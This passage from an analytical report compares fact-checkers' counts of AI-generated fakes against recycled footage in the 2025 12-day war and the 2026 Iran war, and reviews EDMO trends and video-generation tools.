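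AI-made content appeared in 105 of the 534 international fact-checks, or 20%. Content taken out of context, with the wrong time, place or framing, appeared in 470, or 88%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one item could count as both, such as an AI video from May that people reposted in June as war footage.

The overlap makes it harder to say how much of the material was recycled. The 470 out-of-context fact-checks and the 105 AI fact-checks add up to 41 more than the total, so at least 41 must fall into both groups. That leaves between 365 and 429 that dealt with out-of-context material and no AI, roughly three and a half to four times the AI total. Most of this was recycled footage, but it also includes video game footage and some current footage with a false explanation. Misplaced images most often came from China, with 41 cases, ahead of Israel with 27 and the United States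 with 24, while 14 came from video games.

Even so, 20% is much higher than in the opening weeks of the Gaza war, when AI accounted for at most about 3% of BOOM's fact-checks. The samples come from different sets of fact-checkers, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but only an implausibly large bias could explain the whole gap.

Early AI fakes about Gaza were nearly all still images, whereas 73% of the AI fact-checks from the 12-day war dealt with video. Video already dominated misinformation before AI could produce it convincingly. It made up 81% of BOOM's fact-checks in October 2023 and 81.5% in its report for June 2025. This suggests that people began using AI to make fakes in the format they already preferred for false claims about war.

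About 27% of the AI fact-checks dealt with clips or pictures that had been online before the war, mostly for weeks or months. For example, AI pictures of the ruined headquarters of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, dated from mid-May. Counting only AI fakes that first appeared during the war lowers the AI share from 20% to about 14%.

As in other fact-check counts, repeated debunks of the same viral AI image may have inflated the AI share. But old footage is easy to expose with a reverse image search, which would inflate the share of recycled material. Yasur and colleagues mention both problems, and it's hard to tell which is larger. The sample also leans heavily on a few places, since Misbar, a Jordanian organisation, published a quarter of the fact-checks and Indian organisations published another quarter.

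Counting distinct claims gives much smaller numbers. By 26 June, *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker* (Sadeghi, Howard and Lin, 2025) had listed 26 false claims about the war, found on 78 websites. They work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and tracked only claims that Iranian state-linked media had spread, so their list can't show how many fakes there were in total.

### Whom the fakes served

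The coder also judged that 72% of the falsehoods could have helped Iran and 24% could have helped Israel, with no clear beneficiary for the other 4%. Among the AI cases, 90% could have helped Iran and 10% Israel.

These figures don't show who made or spread the fakes. The Jerusalem Post introduced the study as evidence of disinformation "spread by Iran", but a fake of Tel Aviv burning would also count as serving Iran if a teenager in another country posted it for clicks. Iran International's headline, *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025), is more accurate. BBC Verify found that one pro-Iranian account, Daily Iran Military, doubled its followers on X to 1.4 million in under a week. The account had no obvious ties to the authorities in Tehran, and it was unclear who ran it.

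The choice of fact-checkers can affect the balance too. Of the falsehoods the two Israeli groups examined, 57% could have helped Israel and 34% Iran, almost the reverse of the international result. But their sample is small, and one of the groups focuses on Israeli media and politicians. The international organisations had similar results to one another, which makes the 72% more credible.

Combining the percentages shows that AI was involved in about a quarter of the falsehoods that could have helped Iran, but in only about one in twelve of those that could have helped Israel. BBC Verify noticed the same difference, reporting that pro-Israeli accounts mainly reposted old clips of Iranian protests as signs of a coming revolt.

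One likely reason is that the two sides wanted to show different things. Iran has had many real protests, so people who wanted to show Iranians turning on their government had plenty of old footage to use. But nobody had footage of a downed F-35. Crashed or captured aircraft featured in 11% of the AI fact-checks and about 5% of the out-of-context ones. Explosions, which are easy to find on film, featured in 27% of the AI fact-checks and 43% of the out-of-context ones. As with the weeping soldiers in Ukraine, people seem to have used AI most where no suitable old clip existed.

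The subjects of the AI fakes also differed from those in the Gaza war. Physical damage appeared in 56% of the fact-checks of AI fakes, and few of the fakes used individual suffering to move people. Yasur and colleagues call such material "ballistic disinformation" because its purpose is to exaggerate the destruction in the enemy's country. The name fits pictures of a ruined Tel Aviv well, but the fake peace protests less well.

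### Did AI produce most of the falsehoods?

Factnameh's article calls AI's role "central" and describes AI disinformation operating "at scale", but gives no figures for AI fakes or recycled footage. It doesn't claim that AI produced more falsehoods than older methods did, though the phrase "first AI war" is easy to read that way.

Over the full twelve days, the international fact-checks contain far more recycled footage than AI fakes. Factnameh described a different pattern in images of Tehran at the very start of the war, before Iran had retaliated. When the first explosions hit the city on 13 June, its staff expected the usual flood of old pictures but found none, because residents were posting so many real ones. Some people even dismissed a genuine photograph of a body in the rubble as an old picture from Syria.

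Ring, who co-wrote the Israeli study *Ballistic Fakes*, came closest to making the stronger claim. Announcing the study to other internet researchers, Ring called AI the leading tool for producing disinformation, "surpassing traditional manipulation techniques". This is true if "manipulation" means editing a picture or video without AI, which appeared in only 5% of the international fact-checks, but AI did not surpass recycling, which requires no editing. Ring immediately added that most misleading content still used real images and videos out of context.

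EDMO headlined its monthly brief for June 2025 with the claim that AI content "leads the charge of false news" for the first time. Based on its members' reports, EDMO ranked AI videos about the war first among the false stories that circulated most widely in the EU. That ranking reflects reach and doesn't show that most fakes were AI-made. Only 10% of the network's fact-checks on all subjects that month involved AI.

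The ranking also favoured AI because EDMO grouped all the AI videos about the war as one story and ranked it against single claims, such as the rumour that Netanyahu had fled to Greece. If EDMO had also grouped all the recycled clips of the war as one story, they might have come first.

Journalists sometimes used looser wording. In the DW article *How AI fakes are distorting the Israel-Iran war*, Breuer (2025) wrote that misinformation had flooded the internet, "much of it created using AI". "Much" is reasonable, although AI fakes were a minority, accounting for a fifth of the fact-checks.

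## How many AI fakes did the 2026 Iran war produce?

Nobody knows the total. Newspapers, fact-checkers and research groups published at least ten counts during the war, but they counted different things over different periods. Two of the most quoted figures, both counts of views, also cover a lot of material that had nothing to do with AI.

### More than 110 in two weeks

The best count of distinct fakes comes from the New York Times. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reported on 13 March that the newspaper had identified over 110 unique AI-generated images and videos about the war from the previous two weeks. These had spread on X, TikTok and Facebook, and showed Israelis screaming as explosions hit Tel Aviv, Iranians mourning their dead, and missiles and torpedoes striking American warships.

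The figure is a minimum, and probably a very low one. Summers found that one Facebook page had shared at least 18 AI clips of children crying for fathers killed as soldiers, several with the same line of dialogue. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) mentions an account that published seven videos within one minute, apparently from the same prompt. Those two accounts alone produced at least 25 fakes if every clip is counted separately, but only two if clips of the same scene are counted once.

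Thompson gave no matching number for recycled footage, so the count can't show what share of the false material was AI-made.

### From a fifth to a half

Four organisations counted AI fakes alongside other falsehoods, and their results differ widely.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Star, Bangladesh | 28 February–6 March | False Facebook posts | 64 | 34% |
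| Full Fact, UK | To 13 March at the latest | Miscaptioned videos and AI images | 23 | 35% |
| WebQoof, India | To 25 March | Its own fact-checks | Not given | Nearly 50% |
| AFP, worldwide | To 1 April | Its own fact-checks | Over 500 | 20–25% |

AFP's count is the largest. At least 100 to 125 of its fact-checking articles involved AI, and at least 375 didn't. The AI share is barely higher than the 20% that Yasur and colleagues found among international fact-checks of the 12-day war. Chopra (2026) wrote in *What's real anymore?* that AFP's fact-checkers had been debunking false information at "a rate never before seen in such a crisis", but that claim covers falsehoods of every kind, and Chopra gave no figures for earlier wars.

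In *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*, members of WebQoof, the fact-checking team of the Indian news site The Quint, said they had noticed fewer old and unrelated clips in the Iran war than when they covered Ukraine and Gaza. If they are right, AI was replacing recycled footage, at least in the material that reached them. But they published no percentages for the earlier wars, so this remains an impression.

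Timing explains little of why WebQoof found twice the AI share that AFP did. NewsGuard saw false claims about the war shift from misrepresented photos and videos to AI imagery, which would tend to raise the share in later counts. But WebQoof and AFP covered nearly the same period, and AFP's share is lower even though its count runs a week later.

The choice of what to count matters more. AFP counted false information in general, including claims made without a picture. For example, Euronews reported that the Iranian outlet Tasnim had published a claim that 650 American troops were killed or wounded in the first two days, when the US military put its dead at six. Full Fact's total leaves such claims out. The Daily Star's total, in *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge in US-Israel war* (Ayon and Hosen, 2026), includes five text-only posts and six "photocards", graphics that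 present a claim like a news item. Without those 11 posts, its AI share rises from 34% to 42%.

Region and language probably raised WebQoof's share too. The team debunked deepfakes in which India's prime minister, defence minister and foreign minister seemed to support Israel and blame Iran. Accounts based in Pakistan spread several of these. Old footage would not have worked, because the ministers had never said such things on camera. A global network like AFP's, by contrast, also deals with many countries whose leaders nobody impersonated. And a wordless clip of an explosion needs only a new caption to work in another language, so AFP's offices may have seen the same old clips repeatedly.

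Newsrooms also differ in how readily they call something AI. WebQoof uses at least six detection tools, although it warns that they can't be fully trusted. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) is more cautious. It lists 17 fact-checks, of which ten concern real pictures or footage with a false explanation and four concern images that Full Fact attributes to AI. It calls the other three, including a picture of an American B-2 bomber that Iran had supposedly shot down, "fake" or "digitally created" without mentioning AI. The AI share of the list is 24% if those three are not counted as AI and 41% if they are.

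AI-altered images, like those in AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026), are similarly hard to classify, because a newsroom can reasonably file them under AI or under misleading treatment of a real event.

AFP's range of a fifth to a quarter is the best single worldwide estimate, because it is based on hundreds of articles from many countries. WebQoof's figure may well be right for India.

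### Old ships and video games

People on social media used almost every kind of fake to claim that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. US officials said on 1 March that no Iranian missile had come close to the ship. By midday on 2 March, an X post claiming that Iran had sunk it had 8 million views, according to PolitiFact.

Some users shared an AI image of the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) examined a clip of a burning carrier that apparently came from the video game Arma 3. The clip had first appeared on 23 June 2025, with a similar false claim about the 12-day war. Other users shared a picture of the USS Oriskany, a carrier that the United States had deliberately sunk nearly 20 years earlier. A Kenyan member of parliament, Peter Salasya, included it in a post that drew more than 6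 million views. A Bangladeshi Facebook page used imagery of the July 2020 fire aboard the USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego.

In the 12-day war, people seemed to use AI most where no suitable footage existed, as with downed F-35s. Burning warships fit that pattern, since people had plenty of old material and kept using it after AI could have produced something closer to the real ship.

Full Fact identified another old video, supposedly of explosions near a building in Tel Aviv, as a warehouse fire in China in 2015. It had already seen the clip misused after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and after Iran's missile attack on Israel in October 2024. The most viewed post that Ayon and Hosen describe, with 7.4 million views, is a 2014 video of Ali Khamenei that a Facebook user presented as proof that he was still alive. The two AI videos for which they give view counts had 60,000 and 86,000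 views.

Video game footage could spread just as widely. A clip from the combat game War Thunder, in which a damaged American warship shoots down an Iranian jet, passed 7 million views on X. PC Gamer's *A War Thunder clip shared on social media* reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott shared it with the words "Bye bye" and later deleted his post.

The same people often spread both AI fakes and recycled footage. Summers followed the posts of Maram Susli, an Australian commentator who presented footage of a 2023 rocket attack on the Israeli city of Ashdod as "Tel Aviv right now", reused a clip of Iranian strikes from June 2025, and shared one of the AI videos of a weeping child. She seems to have chosen whatever was at hand and fit the story she wanted to tell.

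Some misleading posts used neither AI nor old footage. According to Factnameh's *Iran's Information War*, Iranian state media celebrated the supposed downing of an American F/A-18 jet with a real video in which the missile failed to detonate properly and the jet escaped. Only the description is false in such cases, so a count that sorts fakes into "AI" and "old" has no category for them.

### A billion views of what?

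BBC Verify's view count is the only large one that covers AI fakes alone. Its report, which MyJoyOnline reprinted, put the total at "hundreds of millions" of views in roughly the first week of the war. BBC Verify didn't publish an exact sum or a list of items, but the figure is believable because one video of the Burj Khalifa in flames drew tens of millions of views.

NewsGuard's figure of 21.9 million views on X mostly counts views of recycled footage. An article from the news site Mashable, *Disinformation on U.S.-Iran war takes over the internet* (2026), explains that the posts NewsGuard analysed predominantly used repurposed footage and images taken out of context. AFP's report of 4 March, which SpaceWar carried, described video game clips and AI images of sinking warships and then gave 21.9 million as the views of "such fabricated visuals", which a reader would naturally take to mean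 visuals made with software.

The Mashable article credits the BBC with findings about AI videos and downed F-35s. Those findings match BBC Verify's report on the 12-day war so closely that the article has probably mixed up the two wars.

The largest number comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Chopra wrote that a network of X accounts "posting AI content" about the war had amassed over a billion views. This is accurate, because "posting AI content" describes the accounts, not what was viewed. ISD's *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), a web page summarising Associated Press coverage, goes further. It mentions roughly two dozen accounts that circulated AI-generated content and attributes more than a billion views to "these posts".

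The full study, ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), doesn't support that reading. Its analysts found two groups of accounts that appeared in X's "For You" feed and kept reposting one another. Between 28 February and 27 March, posts by the 23 accounts studied in the larger group got more than 772 million views, and posts by the 18 studied in the smaller group got more than 370 million. Both totals include all the accounts' pro-Iran posts, whether or not they used AI.

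Several of the most successful posts didn't depend on AI. According to ISD, the larger group's most viewed post was about which countries' ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and it had over 16 million views. The smaller group did best with a rumour that Netanyahu was dead, and a single post of it reached 16.5 million views. Its accounts also asked followers questions like "do you stand with Iran". An AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv had more than 11 million views, but it was labelled as AI-made, so it arguably wasn't a fake. Other AI clips, of captured American soldiers and downed jets, had no label and drew millions more views.

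ISD published no separate total for AI posts, so its billion figure can't be added to BBC Verify's figure or compared with it, and the two surely overlap. ISD also thinks the accounts probably used coordinated, inauthentic activity to inflate their popularity, so some of the billion may not represent people.

### Two attacks on one skyscraper

Two fakes about Dubai's Burj Khalifa show how differently fakes can move from posting to correction and enter the counts. There were explosions near the tower, but no missile hit it.

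On 2 March, an X account under the name of Mojtaba Khamenei, the late supreme leader's son, posted a video of the Burj Khalifa in flames. The caption claimed that Iran had fired 1,800 missiles at the tower and that all of them had hit. The account's handle, @MojtabaSpoof, indicated that it was a parody, but some viewers evidently missed this, because at least three outlets published fact-checks of the video. Tereszcuk (2026) debunked it for the American site Lead Stories in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*, using a detection tool that put the likelihood of AI at 99.9%. Anand fact-checked it for India's WebQoof in *This Video of Fire Engulfing the Burj Khalifa in United Arab Emirates*. Thai PBS's *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* (2026) adds that the lower part of the building looks different on Google Maps.

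The other video appeared to show the tower collapsing in a cloud of dust. Twenty hours after an X account posted it, the analyst Tal Hagin complained that it had 10 million views and still no Community Note. A note appeared about a day after the post, when the video had more than 12 million views. AFP, which reported this, gave no later figure, so it's unclear whether the note slowed the video's spread.

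A different collapse video was circulating on Facebook in the Philippines from 1 March. In it, the tower tilts and falls in one piece like a rigid pole, with no dust at first (VERA Files, *Video of Burj Khalifa collapsing, Iran missile attack AI-generated*). Both videos make the same false claim, so NewsGuard, which counts claims, would count them as one, while a list of unique videos would include both.

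### From spring to autumn

AI fakes kept appearing after March. From 6 April, accounts on X shared an AI video of a passenger jet from Dubai crashing near Tel Aviv's airport after an Iranian missile attack. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Dubai plane crash near Tel Aviv’s airport is AI-generated* (2026) found no evidence of such a crash.

NewsGuard's running list gives a rough idea of the pace of false claims. The Quint cited 50 for the first 25 days, or two a day. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had listed 151 by 28 August, adding about two every three days since late March. It had listed 169 by 13 November, adding roughly one every four days since August.

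Besides AI fakes, the list includes misused footage and false accusations that genuine videos are AI-made. One such accusation was that a real clip of Netanyahu joking about his death was AI-made and proved he was dead. NewsGuard described the combined views as "hundreds of millions" both when the list had 50 entries and when it had 169, so the phrase can't be used to measure growth. The slowing pace of new entries probably reflects a decline in new falsehoods, since fresh claims tend to cluster at the start of a war. But the list counts each claim only once, so old fakes can keep circulating without adding to it.

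Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026), from 5 October, gives an example of this. The video has eight clips and a caption about American strikes on 140 targets, which took place on 11 July. None of the clips that Full Fact could trace showed those strikes. One came from Lebanon in February 2026 and another from Gaza in October 2023. Three had the words "render footage" in a corner and dated back to at least 2 March, when a caption described them as "a possible scenario". Users had since passed them off as real attacks on Israel and on Russia. Two more clips, of missiles over a skyline, seemed to be fakes from late March. Counting fact-checks instead of distinct fakes would move these five clips from March to October.

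## Do measures that span several wars support the claim?

Most counts of fakes cover a single war, so comparing two of them also means comparing two sets of fact-checkers. EDMO's monthly totals of fact-checks and the notes that users write on X each cover several years with roughly the same method. Both show far more AI in early 2026 than in 2023 or 2024. But both had already risen to about that level before the Iran war began, and the evidence for a jump since the 12-day war of June 2025 is weak.

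### Fact-checks about each war

The table shows how many fact-checks EDMO's members published about each war. It uses March for Ukraine and Iran because both wars began in the last days of February. The final column divides each war's fact-checks by the number of organisations and by the number of days of war in the month counted (31 for Ukraine and Iran, 25 for Gaza and 12 for the 12-day war).

| War | Month | Organisations | All fact-checks | About the war | Share | Per organisation per week of war |
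|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | March 2022 | 20 | 1,620 | 959 | 59% | 10.8 |
| Gaza | October 2023 | 35 | 1,576 | 573 | 36% | 4.6 |
| 12-day war | June 2025 | 31 | 1,502 | 212 | 14% | 4.0 |
| Iran | March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 665 | 39% | 4.4 |

Fact-checkers wrote far more about Ukraine than about Iran, although fewer organisations took part. EDMO's *A Ukraine-related disinformation tsunami hit Europe in March* (2022) ranks the Ukraine war as the biggest disinformation phenomenon in EDMO's briefs up to that point, ahead of Covid-19, which accounted for 51.5% of fact-checks in December 2021. The March 2022 figures also leave out the first five days of the invasion, when fact-checkers logged false images fastest.

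Several things inflate the Ukraine figure. EDMO's members are European, and a war on the EU's border gets more of their attention than one in the Gulf. The 20 organisations of 2022 also published 81 fact-checks each that month, against about 50 each in March 2026, so the network had probably gained smaller members. EDMO also noted that it had never seen so many identical or similar hoaxes in different countries at once, so the 959 articles cover far fewer distinct falsehoods. Some of those falsehoods did not rely on pictures, such as the widespread story that Ukraine hosted secret American biological laboratories.

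Gaza is a fairer comparison, because it was also a war in the Middle East and almost the same number of organisations replied. The monthly shares are close, at 36% for Gaza and 39% for Iran. But the Gaza war didn't begin until 7 October. If members published at an even pace, it took up about 45% of their output from then on, more than Iran's 39%.

The 12-day war looks small in the raw totals mainly because it was short. Per week of fighting, it produced nearly as many fact-checks as the other two Middle Eastern wars. But fact-checkers surely kept debunking its fakes after the fighting stopped, and spreading the 212 articles over the rest of June would lower the weekly figure from 4.0 to 2.7.

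These totals can hide growth because fact-checkers have limited staff time, but fact-checkers can choose which subjects to cover. They gave 59% of their output to one war in March 2022, so in principle they could have given Iran more than 39% in March 2026. However, they had other pressing work that month, including elections in Denmark and Slovenia and a campaign in Hungary that was full of falsehoods.

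It is therefore fair for EDMO to describe the Iran war as one of the largest disinformation phenomena ever detected in the EU. But its figures do not support the broader claim that this war produced more fakes of every kind than any earlier war.

### AI fact-checks on all subjects

EDMO's AI figures begin in March 2023, so they don't cover the opening of the Ukraine war. EDMO also gave no figure for AI images in its report on October 2023, when the Gaza war began. The table shows selected months since then.

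| Month | Organisations | All fact-checks | Involving AI | AI share | About the 2026 Iran war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 32 | 1,354 | 57 | 4% | – |
| June 2025 | 31 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% | – |
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% | – |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% | – |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | – |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | – |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% | 665 |
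| April 2026 | 34 | 1,644 | 236 | 14% | 174 |
| May 2026 | 32 | 1,558 | 175 | 11% | 44 |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 18 |
| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% | 17 |

The number of AI fact-checks in March 2026 was 5.9 times that of November 2023 and 2.3 times that of June 2025. Part of the growth comes from members publishing more articles overall. The AI share of articles, which removes that effect, was 4.8 times as high as in November 2023 and twice as high as in June 2025. The number of AI fact-checks per organisation rose similarly, from 1.8 in November 2023 to 4.7 in June 2025 and 9.9 in March 2026.

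These AI figures cover every subject, including football and vaccines. They show how common AI fakes had become in general, so the sixfold rise does not measure growth in war fakes.

### The rise before the war

The AI share reached a record 12% in October 2025, a month with no new war. According to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025), three of the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month were AI-made. They showed destruction from Hurricane Melissa, the Louvre theft and Zelensky in platform shoes.

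The share then rose to about 14% in November and 16% in December. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) describes a steady increase over several months, with examples including farmers' protests and supposed Muslim threats to Christmas.

In January 2026 the AI share reached 20%, the same as in March. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) links the January record to several events: the United States captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis, and Iranians protested against their government. People made AI videos of the Iranian protests weeks before the first American or Israeli strike.

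In February the share slipped to 17%. The AI fakes that month included pictures of politicians with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and of Ukrainian athletes at the Winter Olympics, according to EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026). In March, the first full month of the Iran war, the share returned to its January level, with only 13 more AI articles. EDMO reported that the March figure equalled the earlier record.

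How much the war added depends on the share assumed for March without it. A share midway between February's and April's would have given about 264 AI fact-checks in March instead of 338. By that estimate, the war added roughly 75. A straight line through the shares from October to February predicts 20% for March, which would mean the war added none. But the same line predicts 23% for May, when the actual share was 11%, so it deserves little trust.

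After March, the AI share fell as the war became less prominent in the news. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that April had no events as big as those of the previous months, and also mentions the closure of OpenAI's Sora app. EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026) points out that the AI share was back at its October 2025 level by May, when only 3% of fact-checks concerned Iran.

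The recovery in June had little to do with any war. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes it mostly to AI clips of football fans, many of them sexualised. The share also rose in July, according to RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), and fell in August. In September it was 15% again, with fakes about floods in Nepal and Tibet and about forced conscription in Ukraine. Only 17 of the 1,525 articles that month concerned the Iran war (EDMO, *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance*, 2026).

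The AI share seems to follow big news of any kind. January's mix of crises produced as high a share as a major war did, and a World Cup reversed a two-month decline. Some of the people who make AI fakes move between subjects. Maldita.es found a network of TikTok accounts that posted AI videos of protests in Iran and Venezuela and of pro-Palestinian protests. When a war starts, such accounts can switch to fake missile videos, which would raise the number of war fakes by much more than the total number of AI fakes.

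### How many of the AI fact-checks were about the war?

EDMO doesn't publish this number, but its other figures put limits on it. If all 338 AI fact-checks from March 2026 had dealt with the Iran war, they would make up 51% of the 665 war fact-checks. The true number must be lower, because members also debunked AI fakes on other subjects, such as deepfakes of the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar.

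A better estimate requires assuming what share of the 1,025 fact-checks on other subjects involved AI. If it was 17%, as in February, about 173 of them did. That leaves 165 AI fact-checks about the war, or 25% of all war fact-checks. January's higher share would lower the war figure to 134 (20%), and May's lower share would raise it to 223 (34%). February is probably the best guide, because it was the nearest month and the war began only on its last day.

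EDMO's estimate of 25% is at the top of the range AFP found in its own fact-checks. The two figures aren't fully independent, because AFP belongs to EDMO's network. But AFP counted its fact-checks worldwide, and EDMO's estimate draws on 34 organisations, so the agreement is still reassuring.

The same method shows a large increase since the Gaza war. In November 2023, the second month of that war, members published 349 fact-checks about it and 57 on any subject that involved AI. Even if all 57 had been about Gaza, AI would have featured in only 16% of the Gaza fact-checks. Few can have been, because the examples EDMO singled out were about a Ukrainian general, migrants at the Finnish border, a former Czech prime minister and climate activists. If the AI share for Gaza matched the overall 4%, about 15 Gaza fact-checks involved AI, compared with roughly 165 about Iran in March 2026.

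The estimate for Iran is also higher than any monthly total for Ukraine in the winter of 2025–26, when people already had good video generators. EDMO's members published 146 fact-checks on Ukraine in December, 96 in January and 106 in February, counting all fact-checks whether or not they involved AI. But this compares the first full month of one war with ordinary months in the fourth year or later of another, so it doesn't show that the Iran war was unusual for its stage.

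Somewhere between 10% and 44% of the fact-checks about the 12-day war in June 2025 involved AI, a range too wide to be useful. The share was 10% if AI was equally common in fact-checks on other subjects, and 44% if it was as rare in those as it had been in November 2023. EDMO blamed the war for that month's increase in AI content, so the share was probably above 10%, but its data can't narrow the range further.

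The AI total may also somewhat overstate the number of fact-checks about actual AI fakes. In its discussion of AI in March 2026, EDMO included the rumour that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, which people supported by dismissing real videos of him as AI-made. EDMO called this "reverse disinformation" but didn't specify whether the 338 included fact-checks of the rumour.

### Notes on X

Community Notes on X provide a check that doesn't depend on European newsrooms' working hours. Valerie Wirtschafter, writing for Brookings, found more than 5,000 notes referring to AI since the Iran war began. The share of all notes that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to 7–8% by early 2026, about a fivefold increase.

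The rise is large, but much of it came before the war. The share had hovered at 7–8% for about two months when Wirtschafter wrote. She also traces pre-war surges to the Bondi Beach attack in Sydney and to violence by immigration agents in Minnesota, and describes the increase on X as "part of a broader growth over the past few months". In EDMO's figures, too, the AI share was already high when the war began.

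The 5,000 notes also aren't all about Iran. Wirtschafter's search didn't require any mention of the war, so it would count a note about an AI picture of a film star. If AI notes made up 7–8% of the total, X users wrote roughly 60,000 to 70,000 notes on all subjects over the same weeks.

She drew up her list of 29 search terms with help from an AI model. The search presumably matched "ai" only as a separate word, because matches inside words such as "claim", "said" and "Dubai" would have pushed the share far above 8%. Some other terms, such as "bot", are too broad.

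The list also leaves out Sora, Veo and Grok, though it includes older names such as GPT-3 and Bard. A note reading only "made with Sora" would therefore not count. Apart from product names, all the terms are in English, so the search would miss a Spanish note that used "IA" or a German one that used "KI". It would also miss most notes in Persian, Arabic or Hebrew, which could be a large gap for a war in the Middle East.

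Some of these errors could make the growth look smaller than it was. Suppose irrelevant matches such as "bot" made up 0.5% of all notes in both periods. Removing them would leave 1% in 2024 and about 7% in 2026, a sevenfold rise instead of a fivefold one. Omitting the names of newer tools would also make the recent figure too low. The measure would overstate the growth only if irrelevant or mistaken notes had become much more common.

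That may well have happened. X's chatbot Grok flagged real videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fed the rumours about his death. Notes repeating the accusation and notes correcting it would probably both contain the word "deepfake" or "AI", so a single genuine video could add several notes to the count. People are also quicker to accuse each other of using AI once they know how good the tools have become.

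One could measure the problem by sorting a random sample of notes from each period by hand into real AI fakes, false accusations and irrelevant matches. Without such a sample, the notes show that people on X argued about AI several times as often in early 2026 as in late 2024, but they are weaker evidence that AI fakes became more common by the same factor. They also don't show how much of any increase was due to the war.

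### The 12-day war and the 2026 war

The share of each war's fact-checks that involved AI rose steeply between the Gaza war and the 12-day war, from at most 3% at BOOM to the 20% that Yasur and colleagues found. For the 2026 war, the share was 20–25% at AFP, about 25% in the estimate from EDMO's data, 35% in Full Fact's count and nearly 50% in WebQoof's. But the last two counts are narrower, and on the most comparable figures the share rose only a little after June 2025, if at all.

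The number of AI fact-checks about the war rose much more than the AI share. Applying the 20% to EDMO's total for June 2025 gives about 42, compared with roughly 165 in March 2026, nearly four times as many. But the 2026 war covered all 31 days of March, while the 2025 war covered only 12 days of June, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. The rest comes from slightly more war fact-checks per day and the slightly higher AI share.

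The next table adjusts for the wars' different lengths and shows AI separately. The Gaza figures are based on the assumption that AI appeared in 4% of the war fact-checks, which was EDMO's overall figure for November 2023.

| War | AI share used | AI fact-checks per organisation per week | Other fact-checks per organisation per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, October 2023 | 4% | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 12-day war, June 2025 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
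| Iran, March 2026 | 25% | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The weekly rate of AI fact-checks rose almost sixfold between the Gaza war and the 2026 Iran war, but only by about 40% between the 12-day war of June 2025 and the 2026 war. Other fact-checks, which deal largely with recycled footage, fell by a quarter after Gaza and then stayed level. AI fakes may have partly replaced old clips, with most of that change happening by June 2025. Or fact-checkers may have had less time for old clips once they also had AI fakes to check.

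Staff time limits how many fact-checks can be published each week, so the real number of AI fakes could have grown faster than the table suggests. A huge increase is harder to reconcile with AI's share of fact-checks. A 20% share means one AI fact-check for every four others, and a 25% share means one for every three. If AI fakes had quadrupled since June 2025 while other falsehoods stayed level, and fact-checkers had sampled both as before, the share would have reached 50%. That is close to the share WebQoof found in India, but twice the worldwide estimate.

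So if AI fakes multiplied between the two wars, either other falsehoods multiplied almost as much or fact-checkers missed many of the new fakes. The tools were improving, and some fakes certainly went undetected. But for a fourfold increase to stay hidden, fact-checkers would have had to miss two out of three AI fakes of the kind they would have caught nine months earlier. Fakes that nobody recognised also can't explain why researchers in March 2026 thought they were seeing so many.

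## What had changed in the tools for making fakes?

Between the Gaza war and the 12-day war, people became able to make realistic video with sound from a written description. Over the same period, AI's share of war fact-checks rose from about 3% to 20%. By the 2026 Iran war, making such videos and convincing photo edits had become cheap or free, but AI's share rose much less, to perhaps 25%. The smaller rise is a little surprising, because free tools reach far more people than expensive ones.

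### From face-swaps to free video

In February 2022, someone making a deepfake usually had to start with real video of one person, put another person's face on it, and then make the skin, lighting and head movements match. The deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky failed at the matching step.

By October 2023, a one-sentence prompt could produce a realistic still image, though often one with merged hands or too many toes. Video took longer to develop. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the first Sora model, from February 2024, four months into the Gaza war, as the first time video generation "started to seem like it was working".

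The table lists some of the main tools that followed.

| Tool | Released | What it made | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | 8-second video with sound | US only, $249.99 a month |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 26 August 2025 | Still images and edits to photographs | Free for up to 100 edits a day |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 September 2025 | 10-second video with sound | Free by invitation, US and Canada first |
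| Grok Imagine 1.0 (xAI) | 2 February 2026 | 10-second video with sound | No extra charge for X Basic and Premium users |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 26 February 2026 | Sharper still images and faster edits | Gemini app, Google Search and other Google products |

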